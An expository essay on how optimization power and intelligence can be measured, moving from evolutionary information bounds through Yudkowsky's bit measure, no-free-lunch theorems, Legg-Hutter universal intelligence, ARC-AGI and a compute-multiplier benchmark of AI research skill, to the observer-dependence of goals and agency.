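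Worden's main objection is that fitness isn't a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one enzyme is missing, and an eye needs many parts that fit together. He gives the example of a 40-bit innovation that evolves in ten stages, each of which raises fitness by 2% and takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. That comes to 0.03 bits per generation, and he sees no way for sex to speed it up. However, this calculation assumes the stages happen one after another, whereas the speed in MacKay's model comes from improving thousands of sites at once. The example is therefore a good reply for traits whose parts are useless without each other, but not for traits like height, which many genes affect slightly.

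MacKay tested one kind of interaction, in which a pair of bits adds to fitness only if the two differ. Sex was a disadvantage at first because it broke up good pairs, but the sexual population eventually became fitter because it was better at removing mutations.

MacKay attributed the disagreement to how the two models treat competition. In Worden's model, an individual's genes fix its chance of having children, while in MacKay's, individuals compete for a fixed number of places. Worden calls this difference a red herring, but it seems important because, under competition, the death of an individual with many bad bits removes them all at once, and nobody has to compare the survivors with a perfect genome.

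The advantage of sex also depends on how inheritance works. In a model from *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025), a child inherits the average of its parents' values plus random noise. In this model, asexual populations always evolve faster, and sexual ones stop advancing if too much of the visible variation is noise that offspring don't inherit.

### Keeping information against mutation and drift

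Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give a more general limit. They imagine running evolution many times from the same start, with and without selection, and define information as the KL divergence of the distribution of results with selection from the distribution without it. If selection completely determines n bases of DNA and leaves the rest random, this gives 2n bits. They apply the definition to populations, individual genomes and traits, and show that the information in traits can't exceed that in genomes, which can't exceed that in populations.

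Their limit on the population's gain per generation is

gain ≤ m · N · C, where C = Σ x · w · log₂ w

Here x is the frequency of each type and w is its fitness relative to the average. The number m is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. C measures how much selection changes the odds of becoming a parent. For the aphids, C is 0.6 · log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 · log₂ 0.8 = 0.029 bits, so a colony of 100 can gain at most 2.9 bits. The proof splits a KL divergence in two ways, as Wentworth did for optimization at a distance.

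Earlier limits were stricter by a factor of about N because they assumed that selection determines the outcome. Suppose a new variant appears in one of 100 individuals. Selection can guarantee its success by letting only that individual reproduce, which gains log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits at a cost C of 6.6 bits. Much of that cost goes into making the variant spread quickly, which doesn't affect the final result. Weak selection raises the variant's chance of success only slightly above 1%. The gain is tiny, but it can be up to 100 times the cost.

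Maintaining information also takes less selection per bit when selection is weak. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where each good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01 and each site mutated once in 2,000 generations. Selection maintained 88 bits, or 0.088 per site, which corresponds to a good variant at about 67% of sites instead of the 50% expected by chance. This required an average of 0.0012 bits of selection per generation, so the ratio of information maintained to selection required was about 71,000 to 1. Strong selection can maintain only about 0.69/μ bits per bit of selection, where μ is the mutation rate, or 1,400 at the rate simulated here.

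For μ = 10⁻⁸, the formula for strong selection gives 7 × 10⁷ bits, close to Yudkowsky's cap, so his result is roughly right for a genome in which selection removes each harmful mutation as soon as it appears. Without recombination, the limit is of the order of ln(N)/μ bits even at unlimited cost.

According to the formula for the rate, humans' ancestors could have gained 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the genome's capacity, in a million generations with a population of 10,000 and modest selection. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some reversed earlier gains. They don't estimate how much information any real genome contains.

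*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) criticizes Hledík and colleagues' use of KL divergence, partly because swapping the two distributions changes the answer. But there is a good reason for the order they chose, because the reverse can be infinite, as it was for the perfect thermostat. A more serious objection is that nobody can rerun evolution in a natural population. Hledík and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that for some traits, such as how active a gene is, experimenters can measure what random DNA sequences produce and use that as the baseline.

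### Whether evolution maximizes fitness

Whether evolution maximizes fitness depends on how fitness is defined. Suppose one type of plant leaves 3 offspring in wet years and 0.2 in dry years, and another always leaves 1.1. The first has the higher average, 1.6, but over one wet year and one dry year it shrinks to 0.6 times its original number, while the second grows to 1.21 times its original number. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) shows that selection in a changing environment favours the type with the highest average logarithm of fitness. In its model, this is the type whose traits embody the most accurate probabilities for the environment's states.

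Even when external conditions are constant, selection can lower everyone's fitness if an individual's success depends on what the others do. Suppose each tree in a forest of short trees leaves 10 seeds, while a single tall tree among them would get more light and leave 12. When all the trees are tall, each spends energy on wood but gets no extra light, so each leaves 8. A short tree among tall ones would leave only 5. Selection favours tall trees throughout, yet the average falls from 10 to 8. Fisher's theorem still holds, because the lost light counts as a deterioration of the environment.

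Inheritance can also keep a population's average fitness below the maximum. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a severe disease. If people with no copies, one copy and two copies have fitnesses of 0.9, 1 and 0.2, selection brings the gene to a frequency of one in nine and average fitness to 0.91. It can't produce a population in which everyone has one copy, because on average half the children of two such parents have none or two. Fitness still varies, but its additive variance is zero, so selection no longer raises the average.

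Drift is another obstacle. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* explains that drift overwhelms selection when fitness effects are smaller than roughly 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. For Nₑ = 10,000, the threshold is 0.01%. But effects too small to overcome drift at any single site can add up across sites. In Hledík and colleagues' simulation, each site's advantage was 0.4/N, below this threshold, yet together the sites held 88 bits.

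In some models, a quantity called free fitness always increases. Named by analogy with free energy in physics, it is average log fitness minus a penalty for the population's departure from what drift and mutation alone would produce. Maximizing it involves the same kind of trade-off as information-theoretic bounded rationality.

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to connect selection and optimization more generally, in what he calls the formal Darwinism project. He describes changes in gene frequencies with the Price equation, treats each organism as if it were choosing a strategy to maximize its fitness, and proves links between the two descriptions. For example, every organism has the best available strategy if and only if selection won't change expected gene frequencies and no alternative strategy could spread.

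These links don't show that a population will ever reach such a state. Ewens replied in 2014 that selection doesn't maximize fitness in general and that Fisher's theorem never implied it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2016 that neither the theorem nor Grafen's links establish a biologically significant principle of maximization. He suggested looking for principles that hold under particular conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a given trait evolved.

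## Performance across many problems and per unit of resource

Yudkowsky's bit count depends only on how improbable a result was, so it does not account for the time taken to produce it, such as the billions of years natural selection had to produce the eye. A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* objects that exhaustive search, which checks every option and keeps the best, would then get the highest possible score.

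Suppose the delivery van has 20 stops instead of ten. There are then 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible round trips, counting a trip and its reverse as one. A program that checks a million trips per second needs about 39,000 years to check them all. When it finishes, it scores the full 60 bits, the same as a program that finds the shortest trip in a minute.

Someone replied that the measure scores outcomes that actually occur, so deadlines already count if they are part of the environment. If an AI will be smashed in a year unless it has produced something, a search that takes longer than a year is worth nothing. This is true if the search outputs nothing until it ends, but a program that checks trips in random order can use the best one found so far. If the van has to leave in eight hours, the program can check 29 billion trips, and the best of them scores about 36 bits. The commenter accepted the point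 about deadlines but noted that the same algorithm then gets different scores for ten minutes and ten years. On this view, the score belongs to the whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to the algorithm alone.

Deadlines don't resolve another example from the same discussion. Suppose we know x and z and want the number y for which x + y = z. If y could be any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, a calculator that finds it scores 1,000 bits. Solving a logic puzzle with 1,000 true-or-false statements also scores 1,000 bits if only one combination of answers meets the puzzle's conditions, because a random guess is equally unlikely to succeed.

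Subtraction takes a few simple steps per digit. For puzzles of this kind, nobody knows a method whose running time always stays below some fixed power of the puzzle's size, such as its square or cube. Whether one exists is the open P versus NP problem. A program that could solve all these puzzles quickly could also find shortest delivery trips and solve thousands of other hard problems, so it would be far more useful than a calculator, but the bits don't reflect this.

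### Efficient cross-domain optimization

*Measuring Optimization Power* defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. This definition excludes exhaustive search, which isn't efficient, and the calculator, which works in only one domain.

The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes this from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since you can buy a phone that clever engineers designed. Money is useful in nearly every domain, so the "cross-domain" requirement doesn't exclude it, but the "efficient" requirement can if money counts as a resource. Someone who pays $500,000 for a house then gets less credit than a carpenter who builds an equally good one from $100,000 of materials. But the carpenter also spent a year on it, so the comparison depends on how much a year is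 worth.

Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. Hanson objected that this makes little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky agreed that the measure was naive. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per operation, but the second is probably much better designed.

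Random search shows how large the difference could be. If each operation tries one option at random, reaching 40 bits takes about a trillion operations, so the first mind does no better than chance. Reaching 80 bits would take about 10²⁴ operations, or 600 billion times as many as the second mind used. Dividing bits by operations also gives a single random draw, which averages 1.44 bits, a higher score than keeping the best of 1,000, which averages only about 0.01 bits per draw.

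Hanson suggested using a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on several inputs. We could then ask how much a system's output rises when we give it more time or memory. Yudkowsky replied that this still requires a way to value inputs and outputs. Economists use market prices, but those reflect the judgement of the people in the market, so they can't be used to measure how intelligent the economy as a whole is. If a computer program would exchange one unit of memory for two units of processing time, memory may be worth twice as much as processing time, or the program may be bad at using its processor.

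Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He ranks human engineers above natural selection because he expects they would produce far better designs given the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. A partial ordering leaves some pairs unranked. A commenter points out that some minds may not benefit from extra resources, so one system could do better than another with an hour of computing and worse with a day.

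Another commenter asked which domains should count, and suggested that the answer can't be all of them because of the no-free-lunch theorems.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered problems with a finite number of options and a finite number of possible values. A problem is a function f that gives each option a value. A search algorithm evaluates one option at a time and chooses the next from the options it hasn't tried, using everything it has seen so far. For any two algorithms a and b, and any number m of evaluations,

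Σ P(values seen | f, m, a) = Σ P(values seen | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every possible function f. Any score that depends only on the values seen must therefore have the same average for both algorithms.

We can check this for three options, A, B and C, each with the value 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. One search always tries A, then B, then C. The other tries C first, then B if C is 1 or A if C is 0. The table shows the values in the order each search finds them, and how many tries it takes to find a 1.

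| Values of A, B, C | Fixed order finds | Tries to find a 1 | Adaptive order finds | Tries to find a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | never | 0, 0, 0 | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
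| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Each search produces all eight sequences exactly once, though not always for the same functions. Each therefore succeeds on the first try for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and fails for one. Adapting doesn't help the adaptive search because, whatever values it has seen, an untried option has the value 1 in exactly half of the functions that remain possible.

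The same holds for any number of options. Wolpert and Macready point out that, averaged over all functions, an algorithm that always moves uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill. So no search can average more bits of optimization power over all problems than random draws without repeats.

The theorem counts only evaluations of new options and doesn't account for running time. It also covers only algorithms that learn about a problem by evaluating complete options. This excludes a route planner that discards every trip starting with a very long detour, because the planner uses the length of partial trips. It also excludes a program that minimizes (x − 3)² by algebra.

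### Why structured problems escape it

A sharper version of the theorem also applies to smaller sets of problems. When every problem in the set is equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the options always produces a function in the set.

The three functions with a single 1 form a closed set, and every search needs two tries on average to find the 1. If we remove the function in which B is 1, the set is no longer closed. A search that tries A and then C now needs 1.5 tries on average, and one that starts with B needs 2.5.

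*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why the results of earlier trials can't guide a search when the set of problems is closed. Even if we know how many untried options have each value, every arrangement of those values is still equally likely. The paper also gives a property of problems that lets a search among neighbouring options beat blind search.

For closed sets, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of evaluations needed to find one of n best options among N:

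(N + 1)/(n + 1)

If someone shuffled the heights of 1,000 points along a path, any search would need about 500 measurements to find the highest. When the path crosses a hill with a single peak, about 20 are enough, and the difference comes entirely from knowing that the heights have this shape.

Closed sets are rare. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint derive a formula for how many there are. With three options and two values, 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions are closed, and with four options and two values, only 31 of 65,535 are. We can't conclude much from this rarity alone, because nobody chooses problems by picking a set of functions at random, and the closed sets might be the ones that matter.

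Their better argument is that real problems usually have neighbouring options and a limit on how much values differ between neighbours. Suppose the path rises 200 metres in total, but neighbouring points never differ by more than one metre. Shuffling the heights could put the highest point next to the lowest, which would break the one-metre rule. The set of paths that obey the rule is therefore not closed under shuffling, and some algorithms do better on it than others. Hill climbing, for example, is a good way to find the top of this path, while hill descending is a bad one, so the rule doesn't guarantee that any particular algorithm will do well.

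If some problems are more likely than others, all algorithms have the same average performance only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other, with the same values assigned to inputs in a different arrangement, are equally likely. So ranking optimizers by their average performance requires giving some arrangements more weight than others.

### Weighting problems by their simplicity

The best-known proposal for such weights is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment responds each time with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know the environment's rules in advance, so it has to learn how to earn reward.

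In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that guess wins only 18% of the time, while an agent that notices the bias and switches to guessing two heads wins 81% of the time. Neither guess is best for every pair of coins, so the score has to average over environments.

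The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment whose program is 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

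These weights avoid the no-free-lunch result because a short program can describe a smooth hill, while describing most shuffled versions requires listing the height of every point. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

We can't calculate the score exactly because no program can find K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates it by testing agents on randomly generated programs.

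The formula also ignores the agent's use of resources. An agent can be any function from past experience to actions, even one that no computer could calculate. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment at each step, and no computer can run it. So the measure covers many domains but does not address the original objection to brute force.

Another choice is how long to wait for results. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. Another earns 0.2 per turn while it explores for 80 turns, and 1 per turn after that. After 100 turns the first has earned 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the totals are 900 and 936.

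### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program). A program written for one machine can run on another with an interpreter added, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the interpreter. For pure prediction, switching does little harm because it adds only a limited number of errors.

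Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it does much more harm here. Take any rule that a computer can follow, such as "always press the left button". They build a set of weights under which an agent that maximizes its expected reward sticks to this rule:

1. Start with any legitimate weighting of all computable environments. Averaging the environments with these weights gives a mixture, ξ.
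2. Define a new environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the rule. After the first departure from it, ν gives zero reward forever.
3. Choose a small number ε and form a new mixture, ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this weighting is legitimate too.
4. While the agent follows the rule, ν and ξ predict the same observations. Nothing the agent sees can make it doubt ν.
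5. If it departs from the rule, it can expect a reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), because only ξ would still pay anything. If following the rule pays more than ε, the agent never departs.

For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and always pressing left would earn 0.3. The agent expects less than 0.01 from pressing any other button, so it keeps pressing left. Even if another button would earn 0.9 in the real world, the agent never finds out because it never tries that button.

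An agent that only presses the left button can therefore score arbitrarily close to the highest possible intelligence on a suitably chosen machine, and a version of AIXI designed for another machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

We can't exclude a machine just because nobody would choose one in which punishment for pressing the right button has an unusually short program. We need a criterion for a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter found that attempts to supply one had failed. The result shows that simplicity alone doesn't determine the ranking, but not that ordinary programming languages would disagree wildly about ordinary agents.

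### Learning from little experience

A system can also score well because its designers gave it the answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce almost any skill. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills it doesn't yet have. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

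value of the skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples don't already supply. If a system only has to repeat what worked in training, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. If two systems reach the same skill on a harder task, but one needed half as much relevant knowledge and experience in total, that one scores twice as high. Chollet measured these quantities by program length, so they depend on a reference machine and we can't calculate them exactly either.

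His practical test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after the same change, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that people and machines start with similar knowledge.

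Chollet's formula doesn't include computing power, so it doesn't penalize brute force. In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of a hidden set of puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, now reports cost per task alongside the share of tasks solved. This distinguishes a system that solves half the puzzles at a dollar each from one that solves half at a hundred dollars each. Yudkowsky's worry about prices applies here too, since a company can halve its system's cost per task by halving what it charges. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions and compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need.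 Actions have no market price, but counting them ignores how much the system computes before each one.

### Progress per hour of computing

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids combining resources by choosing one and holding much of the rest fixed. It tests how well AI models choose machine-learning experiments and learn from the results. The model describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs it on a single H100 chip. The eight open-ended research tasks include choosing data to train a language model, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing.

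They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. The best human attempt at each task is the standard of comparison:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach it

The score used is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finishes with that score after 40 hours and the model passes it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Unlike a ratio of scores, the multiplier has a clear meaning whatever units the task uses, and it doesn't depend on whether an improvement from 80 to 90 is worth as much as one from 70 to 80.

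Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's older o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so an expert could match its final result in about 3 of the 40 hours. For the best models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how much computing each attempt used. This measure doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The same experiments therefore show a sharp acceleration in hours saved but none in quality gained, possibly because progress slows late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can save many hours without getting a much better final score.

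The 40 hours don't include the model's own thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, which could be chance. The total cost rose by 53%, so the extra thinking looks like poor value for money. Yet the models' advantage over people is even larger in dollars than in hours, because an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

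Jaffe and Sherburn note that the multiplier also depends on the tasks, the time limit, the coding agent and the experts' skill. On four tasks, they hid how the results would be scored, as often happens in real research. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Even among the ordinary tasks, a model's multiplier often varies by a factor of ten or more from task to task, so most of the uncertainty in its average comes from the choice of tasks.

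## How far optimization depends on the observer's choices

Jaffe and Sherburn had to choose tasks, a time limit and a coding agent before measuring anything. Every measure of optimization requires similar choices, and even a system small enough to count by hand can get very different scores depending on them.

### Four coins and one rule

Someone tosses four coins and lays them in a row. A machine then turns over every coin that doesn't match the leftmost one, so the row is equally likely to end up all heads or all tails. The coins can fall in 16 equally likely ways, and they all match in two of them. If the target is a matching row and the baseline is to leave the coins as they fell, the machine scores log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. The table shows how this score changes when an observer changes only one choice.

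| What changes | New choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target | As many heads as possible | 2 bits on average |
| Target | As many tails as possible | 2 bits on average |
| Target | Leftmost coin shows heads | 0.5 bits on average |
| Target | Heads and tails as equal as possible | 0 bits |
| Coarse-graining | Record only the two coins on the left | 1 bit |
| Coarse-graining | Record only the number of heads, and treat all five numbers as equally likely | 1.3 bits |
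| Baseline | The machine follows one of four rules, picked at random | 1.7 bits |
| Baseline | The observer saw how the coins fell | Infinite seven times in eight, otherwise 0 |

The rule treats heads and tails alike, yet the machine averages 2 bits for each of two opposite targets, while untouched coins average only 0.9. The machine averages more because it always produces an extreme result, which scores 4 bits half the time and nothing otherwise. It never touches the leftmost coin, so its average of half a bit for the target involving that coin is the same as would be expected by chance.

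For the random rule, the four possibilities are to leave the coins alone, turn them all over, match them to the leftmost coin, or make heads and tails alternate. Their chances of producing a matching row are 1/8, 1/8, 1 and 0, which average 5/16.

An observer who records only the number of heads can get back to 3 bits by giving the five possible counts their true probabilities, but this requires knowing about the individual coins. Most systems, like the growing plant, have no agreed list of basic states. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) suggests choosing in advance which descriptions are allowed and which quantity to maximize, then using the description that maximizes it. This stops observers from picking whichever description suits them, but a different quantity may lead to a different description.

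Abel, Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that to decide whether a system is an agent, we have to choose its boundary, the variables in our causal model, a test for meaningful goals, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, a stick in someone's hand could be part of the person or part of the surroundings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the perspective instead of the system.

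An optimization score can depend on the observer's choices and still be a fact about the system. A passenger's speed may be zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are facts about the passenger. But physics has a rule for converting one speed into the other, and nobody has such a rule for optimization. We can't work out the machine's score for heads from its score of 3 bits for matching rows.

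### A goal for any behaviour

If we can choose any target, we can make any system, even a rock, look like a perfect optimizer by giving a utility of 1 to exactly what it does and 0 to everything else.

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a ranking in which the best outcome is that the laws of physics hold, followed by a huge number of ways to break them. If we list a million outcomes and count them equally, every system in the universe scores 19.9 bits. The commenter suggests using a sensible baseline, which reduces the score to zero because the laws would have held anyway. This doesn't help when the goal is one exact sequence of 30 coin tosses, which still scores 30 bits against a baseline of fair coins.

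Behaviour also doesn't show how well a system pursues its goal. The coin machine could be pursuing matching rows perfectly or pursuing mixed rows as badly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour can't separate an agent's goal from its way of planning. Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify the right combination either, so they conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as rational, which we can't get from observation alone.

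Rajcic and Søgaard add that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win within an hour. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

### Goals that shorten the description

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argues that we should attribute a goal to a system only if stating the goal and the system's power lets us describe what happens in fewer bits overall, even after counting the bits that state the goal.

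Suppose the coin machine has finished 100 rows and we want to report them. Reporting every coin takes 400 bits. If stating the goal that all four coins match takes 50 bits, each row then needs only one more bit, for heads or tails, and the total is 150 bits. Stating the goal saves 3 bits per row, which equals the machine's optimization power, so it shortens any report of at least 17 rows. If the machine fails one time in ten and leaves a random mixed row, each row takes about 1.75 bits. Stating the goal then still shortens the report, but it takes more rows to make up for the initial 50 bits.

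The made-up goal of producing exactly these 100 rows fails this test. Stating it takes 400 bits, so it saves nothing.

Yudkowsky adds another condition: there must be no better description that doesn't mention goals. The coin machine fails this condition because "the other coins always match the leftmost one" is just as short and doesn't mention goals. The goal of obeying the laws of physics also fails, because it predicts nothing that the laws don't already predict. Goals are useful when we can't predict a system's steps but can predict where it will end up, even after we interfere. For most of us, a strong chess program is such a system. Yudkowsky accepts that this depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind might predict people's behavior from their brains without mentioning goals.

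The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires and asking what it would be rational for it to do. The alternatives are the design stance, which relies on what the system's parts are for, and the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics.

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. A picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture shows black and white bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the stray dots takes fewer bits.

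More than one pattern can be real. In Dennett's example, two people bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both get rich, though they disagree about which dots are noise. Similarly, two people might explain a friend's behaviour by different beliefs and desires and be right equally often. Dennett thinks nothing deeper would settle which account is true, so the choice is up to the observer. But the observer can't choose just any pattern. It has to predict well enough to make money from betting, which Dennett says astrology doesn't.

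Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) formalize the stances in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a "device" by its responses to inputs and an "agent" by the function it optimizes, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each description is, given a system's behaviour. According to MacDermott and colleagues, simpler goals start with higher probabilities. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the result is therefore subjective. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats goals as an optional perspective, and its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether we can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

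### Knowing too much

If optimization power measures surprise, then learning how a system works might seem to make it less of an optimizer, and nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that a programmer who writes an optimization algorithm knows where it will end up, and that this knowledge shouldn't stop the algorithm from being an optimizer.

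Altair replies, as also came up in the two-button example, that the surprise is what you would feel if you believed there was no optimizer, so knowing about the optimizer doesn't change it. He adds that Yudkowsky's bits only measure how far a state moves up an ordering, as length measures an object, and don't define optimization. The commenters aren't fully satisfied, because probabilities, unlike an object's length, seem to depend on the observer's beliefs.

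Another reply uses a robot that tidies a room. If you think the room had one chance in 2,048 of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. The surer you are that the room would have stayed messy, the higher the score. So the objection is wrong about the direction, but full knowledge is still a problem because the score is infinite if you are certain the room would have stayed messy, as it usually is for the observer who saw how the coins fell.

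The same commenter suggests avoiding beliefs by running an experiment with and without the robot, in rooms set up the same way. This gives us frequencies, but someone has to decide which rooms count as set up the same way. If physics were deterministic and we could put every atom back exactly as it was, the room without the robot would end up the same every time, and the probability would again be 0 or 1. We get values in between only by treating many different messes as one starting state, which is a choice of coarse-graining.

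Dennett's account offers another way to avoid making optimization depend on the observer's ignorance. He imagines a chess-playing computer built from trillions of cells in the Game of Life. We could predict every cell perfectly from the rules, but anyone who recognizes the computer can predict its likely next move just by thinking about chess. That much shorter description exists however much we know.

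### Forgetting the right thing

Yudkowsky's baseline requires us to imagine that there is no optimizer, so we have to know what to leave out. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, tries to formalize the intentional stance and argues that this requirement makes the baseline artificial. In the example of the friend who drives you to the airport, if you sampled journeys from your actual beliefs, nearly all of them would reach the airport, because you expect the friend to make up for any detour. Reaching the airport would then score almost nothing.

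Demski suspects that any general procedure for forgetting the friend's goal, and nothing else, would need an "agency detector" to begin with.

An experiment can remove some of this dependence on the observer. Suppose we find matching rows of coins on a table and don't know why they match. We could remove the lamp, the table and the machine in turn, toss the coins again each time, and see when the rows stop matching. This would identify the machine without any theory of agents, but it would also identify the machine's power cable, which is the problem Filan raised with the liver. We would also still have to decide how to divide the scene into removable objects.

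### Attempts to remove the observer

One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares the problem to thermodynamics. Our becoming less sure of ice's state can't be what makes it melt, but that seems to follow if entropy is only our uncertainty. Altair answers with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone knows about either. He suggests that a system is objectively being optimized if its complexity is falling, though he was still working out the mathematics.

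For a row of a thousand coins, this works well. A random row takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and a matching row takes a few dozen at most. With four coins, the choice of programming language can matter more than the coins do. There are also more serious problems:

- Complexity ignores what anyone wants. Painting a mural white reduces its complexity, while a machine that shuffles cards well increases the complexity of a new deck.
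- If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a short program can calculate an isolated system's later state from its earlier one, or the reverse, given the time between them. The complexity of the whole therefore hardly changes, and someone has to choose the part in which it falls.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns irreversible information processing into work towards a goal. Applying this definition also requires choosing a boundary and a coarse-graining.

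Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, makes the description-length test into a measure of goal-directed intelligence. It applies to a policy, a rule that picks an action after any history of actions and observations. For a given goal and set of beliefs about the environment, find the shortest program that would do at least as well as the policy. Then

g = length of that program − length of the goal − cost of the beliefs

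The bits counted for the beliefs are their KL divergence from a universal prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The policy's score is the highest g over all choices of goal and beliefs. If the program takes 10,000 bits, the goal 2,000 and the beliefs 500, g is 7,500 bits. With the goal and beliefs fixed, the program's length is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and shorter programs more likely under the baseline. So g is optimization power minus the bits counted for the goal and the beliefs.

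This deals with the triviality argument, because a goal that rewards only what the policy does is about as long as the policy itself, so g is about zero. The coin machine also scores about zero, because its goal is at least as long as its rule.

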